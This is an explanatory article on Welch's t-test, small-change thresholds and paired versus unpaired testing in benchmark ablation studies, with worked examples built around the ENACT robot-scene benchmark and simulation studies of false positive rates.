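# Welch's t-test and small-change thresholds in benchmark ablation studies

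## What a benchmark ablation compares

Welch's t-test is a statistical test of whether two groups of numbers have different averages. In AI research, it often appears in papers about benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Its builders usually want to know which features of the questions affect the score, such as the style of the images, the position of the camera, or the wording of the prompt. To find out, they change one feature, hold the rest fixed, run the model again, and compare the scores. Researchers call this experiment an ablation. The unchanged condition is the baseline, and the changed condition is the variant.

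The two scores almost always differ, even when the change has no real effect, so researchers need a way to decide which differences deserve attention. One way is to compare each variant with the baseline using Welch's t-test, and also to call any change below a fixed size "small". *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes both the test and the threshold explicitly. Its benchmark, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measures how well models understand the way a robot's actions change a scene.

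### Scores, errors and p-values

The basic measurement in a benchmark ablation is the question-level score, which is the score a model gets on one question. It can be 0 or 1, or a fraction if the benchmark gives partial credit. If a model scores 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on five questions, its mean score is 3 / 5 = 0.6.

The standard deviation measures how far the individual scores typically lie from their mean. Squaring each score's distance from 0.6 and adding the squares gives 0.70. Dividing by one less than the number of scores gives 0.175, and the square root of that is 0.42. This is close to the maximum for scores between 0 and 1, which is about 0.5 when there are many questions and occurs when half the scores are 0 and half are 1.

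A mean over five questions is an imprecise estimate of how the model would do on a thousand similar ones. The standard error measures this imprecision. It is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the value it estimates. For a mean, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. In the example that is 0.42 / √5, or about 0.19, so the mean of 0.6 could easily have been 0.4 or 0.8 with five different questions. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

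A more realistic ablation might use 100 questions, each scored 0 or 1, with the model getting 70 right under the baseline and 62 under the variant. The change, written Δ, is the variant mean minus the baseline mean, so Δ = 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08. A negative Δ means the variant scored worse. Each mean has a standard error a little under 0.05, and if the two sets of scores are separate samples, the standard error of their difference is about 0.067. The drop is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors from zero.

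A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that the baseline and the variant have equal true means. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption holds. For the comparison of 70 against 62, it is about 0.23. If the change of condition had no effect and the comparison were repeated many times with fresh questions, about 23 repeats in 100 would show a gap of eight points or more in either direction. Counting gaps in both directions makes the test "two-tailed". Most researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and this p-value is well above that threshold.

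The p-value depends on the number of questions as much as on the size of the change. With 400 questions per condition and the same 70% and 62%, it falls to about 0.017, and the eight-point drop becomes significant. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way. A large p-value also doesn't show that nothing changed. The 100-question comparison is compatible with anything from a true drop of about 21 points to a true gain of about 5 points.

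### These questions, or questions like them

There is an ambiguity in "did the score change?", and it affects what the standard error should contain.

One run of each condition is enough to show whether the score changed on a fixed set of questions, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If it got 70 of 100 questions right before the ablation and 62 after, its score on those questions fell by 0.08, and no statistical test is needed. If the model's answers vary from run to run, some uncertainty remains. A model that answers a question correctly in seven runs out of ten has a true score of about 0.7 on it, but any single run records a 1 or a 0. This variation is called prediction noise, and running the model more times on the same questions reduces it as far as the budget allows.

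A reader might instead want to know whether the score would change on other questions of the same kind. The 100 questions are then a sample, and a different 100 would have given a somewhat different Δ. This variation is data noise. Only adding questions reduces it, because repeated runs use the same sample.

Benchmark authors nearly always want to make claims about questions beyond those in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues, for example, conclude from their camera experiments that models are biased towards human-like viewpoints, a claim that extends beyond the few hundred puzzles they used. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a large review of language-model benchmarks, similarly describes a benchmark's items as "effectively a sample from a much larger conceptual set". To this extent the t-test is suitable, because it treats scores as draws from a population.

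Few benchmarks draw their questions at random. Of the 445 benchmarks in that review, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% used only convenience sampling, which means taking whatever dataset was readily available. For a benchmark like that, the standard error is still useful because it describes how much the score would vary if the same process had produced different questions, but that process covers a much narrower set than all questions about the ability.

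### What ENACT's authors tested

ENACT tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Its questions come from BEHAVIOR, a simulator in which a robot does household chores, and each question asks the model to put shuffled images or actions in order. In the forward task, the model sees the current scene and a list of actions in the right order, and has to sort the images of later scenes. In the inverse task, the model sees the images in order and has to sort the actions. In one short inverse question, the correct order is that the teddy bear goes into the washer and then the washer turns on.

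The full benchmark has 8,972 questions with step lengths from 3 to 10, and longer sequences are much harder for models. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, scores 87.5% on forward questions of length 3 and 44.1% at length 10, while people stay around 94 or 95% throughout. These figures are pairwise accuracy, which gives partial credit for each step the model gets right. Wang and colleagues use this measure in the ablations because many models score close to zero at long lengths on the alternative, task accuracy, which gives 1 for a fully correct order and 0 for anything else.

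For the ablations in *ENACT*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose GPT-5 mini, because it was good for its price, and InternVL3.5-241B, a large open-weight model. They sampled 50 questions per task at each of three step lengths (3, 6 and 9), for a total of 300, or about 3% of the benchmark. They kept the sample small to save money. The preprint lists the cost of running the models as a limitation and says that a broader evaluation would help to generalize the findings.

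Then they re-rendered the scenes in twelve ways. The question text and the correct answers stay the same across all the settings, and only the images differ. For each variant they ran a two-tailed, unpaired Welch's t-test against the baseline. An unpaired test treats the two sets of scores as separate, unrelated samples, and they justify the choice by noting that the model answers each question in an independent session. They call a result significant if p is below 0.05 and a change small if |Δ| is below 0.05. (The two 0.05s have nothing to do with each other. One is a probability, and the other is five percentage points of accuracy.)

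The results for GPT-5 mini look like this:

| What changed | Baseline | Variant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering | Ray tracing with default effects | Photo-like restyling by an image model; path tracing; ray tracing with effects off | All p at least 0.2, changes small |
| Field of view | Aperture 40 | Aperture 30 | Not significant, p above 0.1 |
| Field of view | Aperture 40 | Aperture 60; aperture 80; fisheye lens | Significantly worse in both tasks, p at most 0.01 |
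| Camera height | 1.75 m | 0.5 m higher | Forward: Δ = −0.13, significant. Inverse: Δ = −0.06, not significant |
| Camera height | 1.75 m | 0.25 m lower | Not significant in either task |
| Robot appearance | Black and white | White; random color in each frame; skin tone | All p above 0.10, \|Δ\| below 0.05 |

InternVL3.5-241B showed no significant effect of rendering or robot appearance either. Its camera results were less significant than GPT-5 mini's, but Wang and colleagues point out that |Δ| stayed above 0.05 for the unnatural cameras in the settings where GPT-5 mini's drop was significant. They treat this as a sign of the same weakness, so they give some weight to the size of a change even when it isn't statistically significant.

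Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude from these results that the models are robust to changes in rendering and the robot's appearance, but sensitive to camera views that differ from a standing person's. The evidence for the camera effect looks strong, because three separate lens changes all gave p-values of 0.01 or less in both tasks. The evidence on camera height is weaker. The project website lists a high camera among the things that "harm models' performance greatly", but the inverse-task result of −0.06 is not significant, although it is also not small by their own cutoff.

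In the same part of the paper, Wang and colleagues check whether simulated images are a fair stand-in for real ones, but the comparison is not an ablation in this sense because the questions changed along with the images. They filmed three real scenes, built 960 new questions from the videos and ran InternVL3.5-241B on them. At length 3 the model scored 80.0% on the real forward questions, against 75.8% in the simulator, and at length 9 it scored 26.9% against 27.9%. These scores are close, but if the real questions happened to be a bit easier, that could hide a drop in accuracy caused by the real images.

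### What stands behind a heatmap cell

Wang and colleagues present the ablations as heatmaps, where darker red means a more significant result. The paper leaves some doubt about each of three things a reader needs to know to reinterpret the cells.

The main text defines Δ as baseline minus variant, which would make a drop in accuracy positive. In the heatmap caption, however, a negative Δ means that the variant did worse. The results follow the caption's convention, giving Δ = −0.13 where the high camera "reduces" forward accuracy, so the formula in the main text appears to be a mistake. This doesn't affect the size cutoff, which ignores the sign.

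The number of questions per cell is harder to determine. Neither the text nor the captions give it, or state whether a cell pools the three step lengths. Each condition contributes 150 questions to a cell if the lengths are pooled, or 50 if each length has its own cell. Wang and colleagues describe some results as holding "across QA types and step lengths", which suggests separate tests. But they quote a single Δ for the high camera in each task, and the bar charts in their appendix have one bar per setting, task and model, which suggests pooling. The public dataset doesn't settle the question. MLL-Lab's *ENACT* release on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site, consists of an archive of questions and a README file, and the fields that MLL-Lab describes there cover the household task, the images, the prompt and the correct order, but not any model's answers.

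A rough calculation favors pooling. Suppose the question-level scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible for partial-credit scores on questions of mixed difficulty. With 150 questions per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 0.046. The forward drop of 0.13 is then 2.8 standard errors, which is clearly significant, and the inverse drop of 0.06 is 1.3, which isn't. This matches what Wang and colleagues report. With 50 questions, the standard error rises to 0.08, and the drop of 0.13 would have a p-value of about 0.11. That drop could still be significant if the standard deviation were below about 0.33, so 150 seems the better guess but isn't certain.

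Wang and colleagues compute pairwise accuracy for a set of questions by dividing the number of correct steps by the total number of steps. If the cells do pool lengths, a question of length 9 therefore counts three times as much as a question of length 3. A t-test on question-level scores instead compares plain means, in which every question counts equally.

If one question of length 3 has every step right and one of length 9 has three steps right, the plain mean of the two scores is (1 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.67, while the step-weighted score is 6 / 12 = 0.50. The gap is smaller in real data. GPT-5 mini's forward results on the full benchmark are 87.5%, 63.4% and 46.7% at lengths 3, 6 and 9. With equal numbers of questions at each length, the plain mean would be about 66% and the step-weighted score about 59%.

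Step weighting also changes an ablation's Δ whenever the variant hurts long questions more than short ones. If a camera lowers the score by 0.05 at length 3, 0.10 at length 6 and 0.20 at length 9, the plain means differ by about 0.12 and the step-weighted scores by about 0.14. A heatmap cell could then show a Δ of −0.14 beside a p-value computed for a Δ of −0.12. That mismatch is minor for a large effect, but close to the 0.05 cutoff it could decide whether a change is labeled "small". Within a single step length the two averages are identical, so there is no mismatch.

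The p-values refer to the population of questions that could be drawn from the same recordings. ENACT defines this population more clearly than most benchmarks do, because its algorithm gives every valid sequence of frames in a recording an equal chance of being picked. A single recording can yield up to millions of questions. But ENACT draws all its questions from 29 hand-selected household activities, with one recording of each, so the number of questions provides little evidence about whether the camera effect would hold for another activity.

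### How common such testing is

In a review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of language model benchmarks, or about 71 of 445, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The team started from 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them down to those that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then coded the papers on a fixed list of questions.

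A paper with error bars and no test at all would fall in that category, so the share that tested each difference must be 16% or lower. The coding was also somewhat noisy. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But that average covers thirty questions, and whether a paper reports a statistical test is probably one of the easier ones to agree on. I would not expect better coding to raise the 16% to a majority.

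*EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of how AI evaluations fail, repeats the 16% figure but notes that it does not make every reported difference noise. Plenty of untested differences are surely real. If a benchmark scores each answer 0 or 1, readers can do a rough check even when the paper doesn't report standard errors, because the standard deviation follows from the mean. For example, a score of 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.046. Readers can't do this for partial-credit scores such as ENACT's pairwise accuracy, because the same mean can have very different standard errors, depending on whether a model gets half the steps right on every question or gets half the questions entirely right and the rest entirely wrong.

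## How Welch's t-test works

Welch's t-test uses six numbers: the mean score, standard deviation and number of questions for the baseline, and the same three for the variant. It divides the change in the mean by the standard error of that change, then converts the result into a p-value.

### The calculation

Write x̄₁, s₁ and n₁ for the baseline's mean, standard deviation and number of questions, and x̄₂, s₂ and n₂ for the variant's. The test statistic is

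t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The numerator is Δ and the denominator is its standard error. A variance is a squared standard deviation, and s²/n is the variance of a mean over n questions. The formula adds the variances of the two means because a chance error in either mean shifts the difference. This assumes that the two samples are independent, so their errors have no tendency to cancel.

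Suppose a model averages 0.70 (standard deviation 0.30) on 150 baseline questions and 0.57 (standard deviation 0.38) on 150 variant questions. The drop of 0.13 matches the one Wang and colleagues found for ENACT's high camera, but the other numbers are illustrative.

- The variance of the baseline mean is 0.30² / 150 = 0.00060.
- The variance of the variant mean is 0.38² / 150 = 0.00096.
- The standard error of Δ is √(0.00060 + 0.00096) = 0.0395.
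- The test statistic is t = −0.13 / 0.0395 = −3.29.

The drop is 3.29 standard errors from zero. If the true standard deviations were known and the change of condition had no effect, t would follow a normal curve, and values beyond ±1.96 would occur 5% of the time. But s₁ and s₂ are estimates, and sometimes they are too small by chance, which puts t too far from zero. The t-distribution allows for this by giving more probability to extreme values than the normal curve does.

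How much more depends on the degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how much data went into estimating the standard error. With 5 degrees of freedom, the cutoff for p = 0.05 is 2.57. With 30 it is 2.04, and with 283 it is 1.97, which is almost the normal value. Welch's test calculates the degrees of freedom, ν, from the data. If a₁ = s₁²/n₁ and a₂ = s₂²/n₂, then

ν = (a₁ + a₂)² / (a₁²/(n₁ − 1) + a₂²/(n₂ − 1))

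This is the Welch–Satterthwaite equation. In the example, it gives about 283 degrees of freedom, so a t of −3.29 has a p-value of about 0.001. The 95% confidence interval for the true change is Δ plus or minus 1.97 standard errors, or −0.21 to −0.05.

### Why unequal variances are a problem

The older Student's t-test, from 1908, assumes that the two populations have the same variance and pools the two samples to estimate it. If the assumption holds and the scores are normally distributed, Student's t follows a t-distribution exactly, with n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom.

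Without the assumption of equal variances, the distribution of t depends on the ratio of the two true variances, which is unknown. Statisticians call this the Behrens–Fisher problem, after Walter-Ulrich Behrens and Ronald Fisher, who worked on it in 1929 and 1935. Bernard Welch developed an approximate solution in papers of 1938 and 1947. He kept the two variances separate and looked for the t-distribution that best fits the resulting statistic.

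The equation for ν comes from matching two variances. If scores are normal with true variance σ², a sample variance from n scores has a variance of 2σ⁴/(n − 1). The squared standard error a₁ + a₂ therefore has a variance of 2a₁²/(n₁ − 1) + 2a₂²/(n₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ now stand for their true values. A single variance estimate with ν degrees of freedom and the same average would have a variance of 2(a₁ + a₂)²/ν. Setting the two variances equal and solving for ν gives the equation. The true variances are unknown, so the researcher uses the sample variances in their place.

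There is good reason to expect unequal variances in benchmark scores. If every score is 0 or 1 and the model gets a share p of questions right, the variance is p(1 − p). A variant that lowers accuracy from 95% to 70% raises the variance from 0.0475 to 0.21, more than four times as much. The effect is slight in the middle of the range, where a drop from 70% to 57% raises the variance only from 0.21 to 0.245.

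With partial credit, p(1 − p) is an upper limit on the variance, where p is the mean score. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the mean of the squared scores can't exceed the mean score. A difficult camera angle might turn many half-right answers into a mix of fully right and fully wrong ones, which would raise the variance even if the mean stayed the same.

### One tail or two

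Unlike a two-tailed test, a one-tailed test counts change in only one direction, which the researcher has to pick in advance. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* that a one-tailed test can be used when there is a prior reason to expect one side to do better.

Most ablations have no such reason. Restyling images to look like photographs could help a model trained mostly on photographs, or it could hurt by smearing small objects. Even when a drop seems likely, as with a fisheye lens, researchers would presumably want to report a large gain if they found one, and a gain can never be significant in a one-tailed test for drops.

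The choice between a one-tailed and a two-tailed test matters most for borderline results, because the one-tailed p-value is half the two-tailed one when the change goes in the expected direction. A drop with a two-tailed p of 0.084 has a one-tailed p of 0.042. If a researcher picks the tail that matches the data after seeing it, the false positive rate at the 0.05 level becomes 10%.

### A standard case

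A standard deviation of 0.35 and 150 questions in each of the two conditions are useful reference values for judging typical results. The standard deviation is assumed, not measured in ENACT, and lies between the 0.30 and 0.38 of the worked example. The likely number of questions behind each ENACT heatmap cell is 150.

The standard error of Δ is then 0.35 × √(2/150) = 0.040. With 298 degrees of freedom the cutoff is 1.97 standard errors, so a change is significant only if |Δ| is more than about 0.080. A change of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.22, and a change of 0.10 has a p-value of about 0.014.

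The smallest significant change is proportional to the standard deviation. It is about 0.068 when the standard deviation is 0.30 and about 0.091 when it is 0.40. When scores are 0 or 1 and accuracy is near 70%, the standard deviation is 0.46, so a change has to exceed about 0.10 to be significant.

### Equal numbers of questions

In most ablations the model answers the same number of questions, n, under each condition, so Welch's and Student's tests give the same t. Student's pooled variance is a weighted average of s₁² and s₂². Equal sample sizes make the weights equal, so the pooled variance is (s₁² + s₂²)/2. Multiplying this by 2/n and taking the square root gives Student's standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²)/n). Welch's formula gives the same standard error when n₁ = n₂ = n.

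The two tests can differ only in their degrees of freedom. Student's test always uses 2n − 2, while Welch's ν lies between n − 1 and 2n − 2, and equals 2n − 2 when the two sample variances are equal. With 150 questions per condition, ν ranges from 149 to 298, and the cutoff for t falls from 1.976 to 1.968 across that range. The tests can therefore give different results only when t lies between those two cutoffs. In the worked example, their p-values differ by less than 0.00001.

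For a balanced ablation of this size, then, it hardly matters which of the two a paper uses. The choice can matter if the authors drop answers they can't parse, because a variant that causes many formatting failures will end up with fewer scores than the baseline. Scoring those answers as 0 keeps the sample sizes equal but changes what the mean measures.

### What simulations show about the error rates

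A good way to check a test is to simulate data in which the null hypothesis is true and count how often the result is significant. At the 0.05 level, this should happen 5% of the time. Ruxton (2006), in *The unequal variance t-test is an underused alternative to Student's t-test*, reports simulations of this kind by Coombs, Algina and Oltman (1996). They drew both samples from normal distributions with equal means and varied the sample sizes and standard deviations (SD).

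| Size of sample 1 | Size of sample 2 | SD 1 | SD 2 | Student's false positives | Welch's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| 11 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 15.5% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 25 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 4.8% |

Student's test goes badly wrong only when both the sample sizes and the standard deviations differ. The error comes from pooling the variances. With 11 scores from the more variable population and 21 from the other, the larger sample dominates the pooled variance, which averages 6. This gives a standard error of about 0.91 when the true value is 1.23, so the false positive rate triples. When the larger sample is the more variable one, the pooled standard error is too big, so Student's test produces too few false positives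 and would also miss real differences.

With 25 scores in each sample, both tests have false positive rates close to 5%, even when one standard deviation is four times the other. This row is the most similar to a benchmark ablation, which typically has more questions and a smaller difference in spread.

Ruxton recommends using Welch's test routinely, since it performs almost as well as Student's test when the variances are equal. Delacre, Lakens and Leys argue that equal variances are rare in psychology, and they make the same recommendation for that field in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (2017).

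Both papers also advise against a common two-step procedure, in which a researcher first tests whether the variances are equal and then chooses between Student's and Welch's tests. Ruxton cites work showing that this procedure controls false positives less well than always using Welch's test. With small samples, a test of the variances often misses a real difference, and the researcher then uses Student's test where it is unreliable. Some software prints both t-tests, and Ruxton advises deciding beforehand which one to read.

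### Objections to Welch's test as the default

The simulations above used normal distributions. De Winter (2025), in *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, confirmed that Welch's test does well with normal distributions, but found too many false positives when the distributions were skewed and the sample sizes were unequal. Curtis (2024), in *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*, similarly warned users of the statistics program R that Welch's test can produce extremely low p-values in realistic situations.

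Suppose one sample has 10 scores, all of them 0, and the other has 10,000 scores, of which 1% are 1 and the rest are 0. If the true rate is 1% in both populations, a sample of 10 will be all zeros about 90% of the time. But the small sample has a variance of zero, so Welch's standard error comes entirely from the large sample and is only 0.001, which gives a t of about 10 and a tiny p-value. Student's test pools the variances and gives a much more sensible t of about 0.3.

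This failure requires very unequal sample sizes. If the samples are the same size, the two tests have the same t, so switching to Student's test won't correct a bad result from Welch's. Skewness is also less of a problem with equal sample sizes. When the two conditions have the same distribution and the same number of questions, the skewness of their means cancels in Δ.

De Winter also argues that the situation Welch's test was designed for, equal means with unequal variances, is often implausible. This is right for questions scored 0 or 1, because a true mean of p gives a variance of p(1 − p). Equal true means therefore imply equal true variances, so Student's assumption of equal variances holds under the null hypothesis. The argument is weaker with partial credit, because a variant can change how the credit is spread over questions without changing its average.

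As an alternative, de Winter suggests tests that compare whole distributions, such as the Anderson–Darling and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. These are less suitable for testing whether an ablation changed the mean score, since they can give a significant result when only the spread has changed. Colas and colleagues reject the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test because it can't show which of two algorithms is better.

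### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The most relevant simulations from AI research concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Training the same algorithm twice gives different results because each run starts from a different random seed, a number that sets the program's random choices. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compared six tests on simulated scores of this kind, drawn from a normal distribution, a bimodal one with two separate peaks, and a log-normal one with a long tail on one side. It also used real scores from 192 training runs of each of two algorithms.

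For each combination, Colas and colleagues gave the two distributions the same center, drew samples of various sizes, and repeated the comparison at least a thousand times. Student's and Welch's tests were the most robust, and Welch's always had a slightly lower false positive rate. That rate was still too high in some conditions, reaching about 7% when both distributions were log-normal and one had twice the standard deviation of the other, and about 10% when one was normal and the other was log-normal and more variable. The high rates persisted in samples of more than 50. They therefore recommend using Welch's test with a stricter significance level, such as 0.01, when the shape of the data is in doubt.

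Scores between 0 and 1 can't have the long tail of a log-normal distribution. When the average benchmark score is in the middle of the range, the question scores look more like the bimodal case, with many fully right and many fully wrong. For bimodal scores, Welch's test had too high a false positive rate only in samples of fewer than 10, which is reassuring for ablations with 150 questions per condition.

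In the same simulations, Colas and colleagues also evaluated the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of scores instead of their means and which textbooks often recommend for data that aren't normal. Its false positive rate was above 10% at every sample size when both distributions were bimodal and one was twice as variable as the other.

### Scores near 0 or 1

The t-test assumes normally distributed scores, but it can still be used when each score is 0 or 1 if there are enough of them. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent scores is approximately normal even when the individual scores are not. The closer the mean is to 0 or 1, the more scores are needed.

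In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this approximation works for language model evaluations. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the usual standard error. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for comparisons between two models also contained the true value too rarely.

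The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over easy and hard cases. A model with a true accuracy of 98% will get a perfect score on 100 questions about 13% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true accuracy. These misses, together with a few others, lower the coverage to about 87%. At 70% accuracy, a perfect score on 100 questions almost never happens, and the approximation is much better.

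An ablation near the top of the scale can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 50 right under the baseline and 45 out of 50 under the variant. Welch's test gives t = −2.33 with 49 degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.024. But there are only five wrong answers in total. If five errors fell at random among the 100 answers, they would all land in the same condition about 5.6% of the time. By that more direct calculation, the result isn't significant. (If the model gets everything right under both conditions, Welch's formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer at all.)

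For the accuracy of a single model on questions scored 0 or 1, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero width at 100%, or a simple Bayesian interval. Neither applies directly to partial credit. ENACT's 150 questions per cell are within the range they warn about in their title, "fewer than a few hundred", but most of GPT-5 mini's forward scores are far enough from 0 and 1 for the t-test to be a reasonable approximation. The t-test would call for more caution in a cell containing only short questions, because the model scores highest on those.

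### Very small samples

Researchers also use Welch's test to compare training methods, where each observation is a complete training run. Runs are expensive, so the samples can be tiny. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm with the same settings, and Welch's test found a significant difference (p = 0.031). One such result doesn't show that the test is faulty, since a 5% significance threshold should produce a false positive in about one of every 20 comparisons like this. But when they randomly split 42 runs of one algorithm into pairs of small samples, the false positive rate at five runs per side was somewhat above 5%.

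Missing real differences is usually the bigger problem. In another of their examples, two versions of an algorithm had mean scores of 3,523 and 4,905 over five runs each, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's t-test gives t = 1.85 with about 7 degrees of freedom and p = 0.1. With ten runs each, the gap was similar, but p fell to 0.0037.

In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) used Welch's test with only three runs per method. They removed components one at a time from an image classifier designed to estimate its own confidence accurately. They chose Welch's test because the methods had different variances and the samples were small. Unequal variances are a good reason to choose it, but small samples are not, because no t-test makes up for having only three observations per method.

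With three runs on each side, the test has between 2 and 4 degrees of freedom, so the cutoff for significance is between 2.78 and 4.30 standard errors. When Ray and Srivastava replaced the classifier's three-layer network with a two-layer one, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.6%, but even this drop was not significant (p = 0.089). Colas and colleagues simulated normally distributed data and found that Welch's test with three runs per side detected a true difference of one standard deviation only 11.5% of the time, and a difference of two standard deviations 37% of the time.

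This affects how to read the other results in the *VOLTA* ablation. Removing any of four extra training objectives changed accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points and had no significant effect on any measure. Ray and Srivastava conclude that these objectives are unnecessary. They may well be right, but the classifier's accuracy varied by about half a point between runs in their main experiments. At that level of variation, three runs of each version could show a significant difference only if the observed gap were more than about 1.1 points, so the tests can't rule out a smaller benefit. They list the three seeds as a limitation and attribute the number to their computing budget.

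## Do independent sessions justify an unpaired test?

Welch's t-test assumes that the baseline scores and the variant scores are independent samples. Wang and colleagues give one reason for thinking that ENACT's scores meet this assumption, which is that "each question is evaluated in an independent session". Spelled out, their argument is:

1. The model answers each question in a fresh session.
2. So no answer influences another.
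3. So the baseline scores and the variant scores are independent samples.
4. So an unpaired test is appropriate.

The first step of the argument is sound, because fresh sessions prevent one answer from influencing another. If a model instead answered 150 questions in one long conversation, an early mistake could affect later answers, and a model that had just seen the baseline version of a question might repeat its answer for the variant. The last step is also sound, since an unpaired test requires independent samples.

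Even if no answer influences another, the two sets of scores may not be independent samples. Two things can be statistically dependent without influencing each other if they share a cause. For example, two strangers in the same city tend to carry umbrellas on the same days because the same rain falls on both.

In ENACT, the shared cause is the question, because only the images differ between settings. A question with nine nearly identical kitchen scenes is harder than one with three very different scenes, whatever the camera height. A model that does badly on a question in the baseline will therefore probably do badly on it in the variant too, even if it answers in separate sessions.

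Suppose a model always gets certain questions right and the others wrong, and the variant has no effect. The two sets of scores are then identical, even though every answer comes from its own session. A benchmark that happens to include many easy questions raises both means by the same amount, so Δ is always zero. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 50%, Welch's formula still gives Δ a standard error of about 0.07.

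Sida Wang (2025), who did not work on ENACT, compares the two situations to school exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the same ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

### The missing covariance

The size of the error follows from a simple model of a question-level score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes each score as the sum of a question mean and a random part:

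s = x + ε

The question mean x is the average score the model would get on that question over many runs. The random part ε is the deviation from x on a single run, and it averages zero. If a model answers a question correctly in seven runs out of ten, x is 0.7, and ε is 0.3 on a correct run and −0.7 on an incorrect one.

Miller uses the formula to compare two models, but it works equally well for one model under two conditions. Write A for the baseline and B for the variant, so that each question has the scores s_A = x_A + ε_A and s_B = x_B + ε_B. Covariance measures how far two quantities tend to be above or below their averages together. The covariance of the two scores has four parts:

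Cov(s_A, s_B) = Cov(x_A, x_B) + Cov(x_A, ε_B) + Cov(ε_A, x_B) + Cov(ε_A, ε_B)

The two middle parts are zero because ε averages zero on every question, whether the question is easy or hard. Independent sessions make the last part zero. They have no effect on Cov(x_A, x_B), which is positive whenever the same questions tend to be hard in both conditions. The variance of Δ over n questions is therefore

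Var(Δ) = [Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)] / n

Welch's formula leaves out the covariance term. A paired test, which works from the score difference on each question, includes it.

If the two conditions have equal variances, the correct standard error is the unpaired one multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores (their covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1).

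Miller gives an example in which scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives each condition a variance of 1/12, and the correlation is 0.5. The unpaired variance per question is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The covariance is 1/24, so pairing lowers the variance to 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, which is half. (Miller puts the reduction at a third, but this appears to be an arithmetic slip, since the formula gives a half.)

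Welch's test gives the wrong standard error even if the ablation is only about these particular questions. In that case, the only uncertainty comes from the random parts, which fresh sessions do make independent. But Welch's test calculates the standard deviations from the spread of scores across questions. Much of that spread exists because some questions are harder than others, which adds no uncertainty when the questions are fixed.

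This narrow reading also doesn't fit the conclusions benchmark authors draw. Wang says it suits cases like a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the only goal is to do well on that list.

### The case for the unpaired test

The covariance term is subtracted, so leaving it out makes the standard error too large when the covariance is positive. The unpaired test is then conservative. At a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error is 0.71 times the unpaired one, so a change that just reaches the usual cutoff of 1.96 unpaired standard errors is 2.77 correct standard errors from zero. The nominal 5% test therefore has a false positive rate of about 0.6%.

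ENACT's results for the three lens changes therefore hold under either test. At a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would lower a p-value of 0.01 to about 0.0003.

Positive covariance is a safe assumption for most ablations. Miller expects it even between unrelated models, and one model's scores under two conditions should correlate at least as strongly. But the covariance can be negative. Suppose each question has two options, the model always picks the first one, and the variant swaps their order. Every question the model got right in the baseline is then wrong in the variant, and the other way round, so the correlation is −1. If half the correct answers come first on average, the swap doesn't change the true mean, but the unpaired test would give a significant result about 17% of the time.

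Another advantage is that an unpaired test needs very little information. A reader can do one with two published means and their standard errors, and Miller points out that this works even if the two reports used different random subsets of the questions. For a paired comparison, a reader needs the question-level scores, or at least their correlation. With the correlation, the paired standard error is

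SE(Δ) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 ρ SE_A SE_B)

Miller recommends publishing this correlation along with the paired differences and their standard errors. Few benchmark papers do, so most readers can only do the unpaired calculation. The people who ran the ablation don't have this limitation, because they already have the score for each question.

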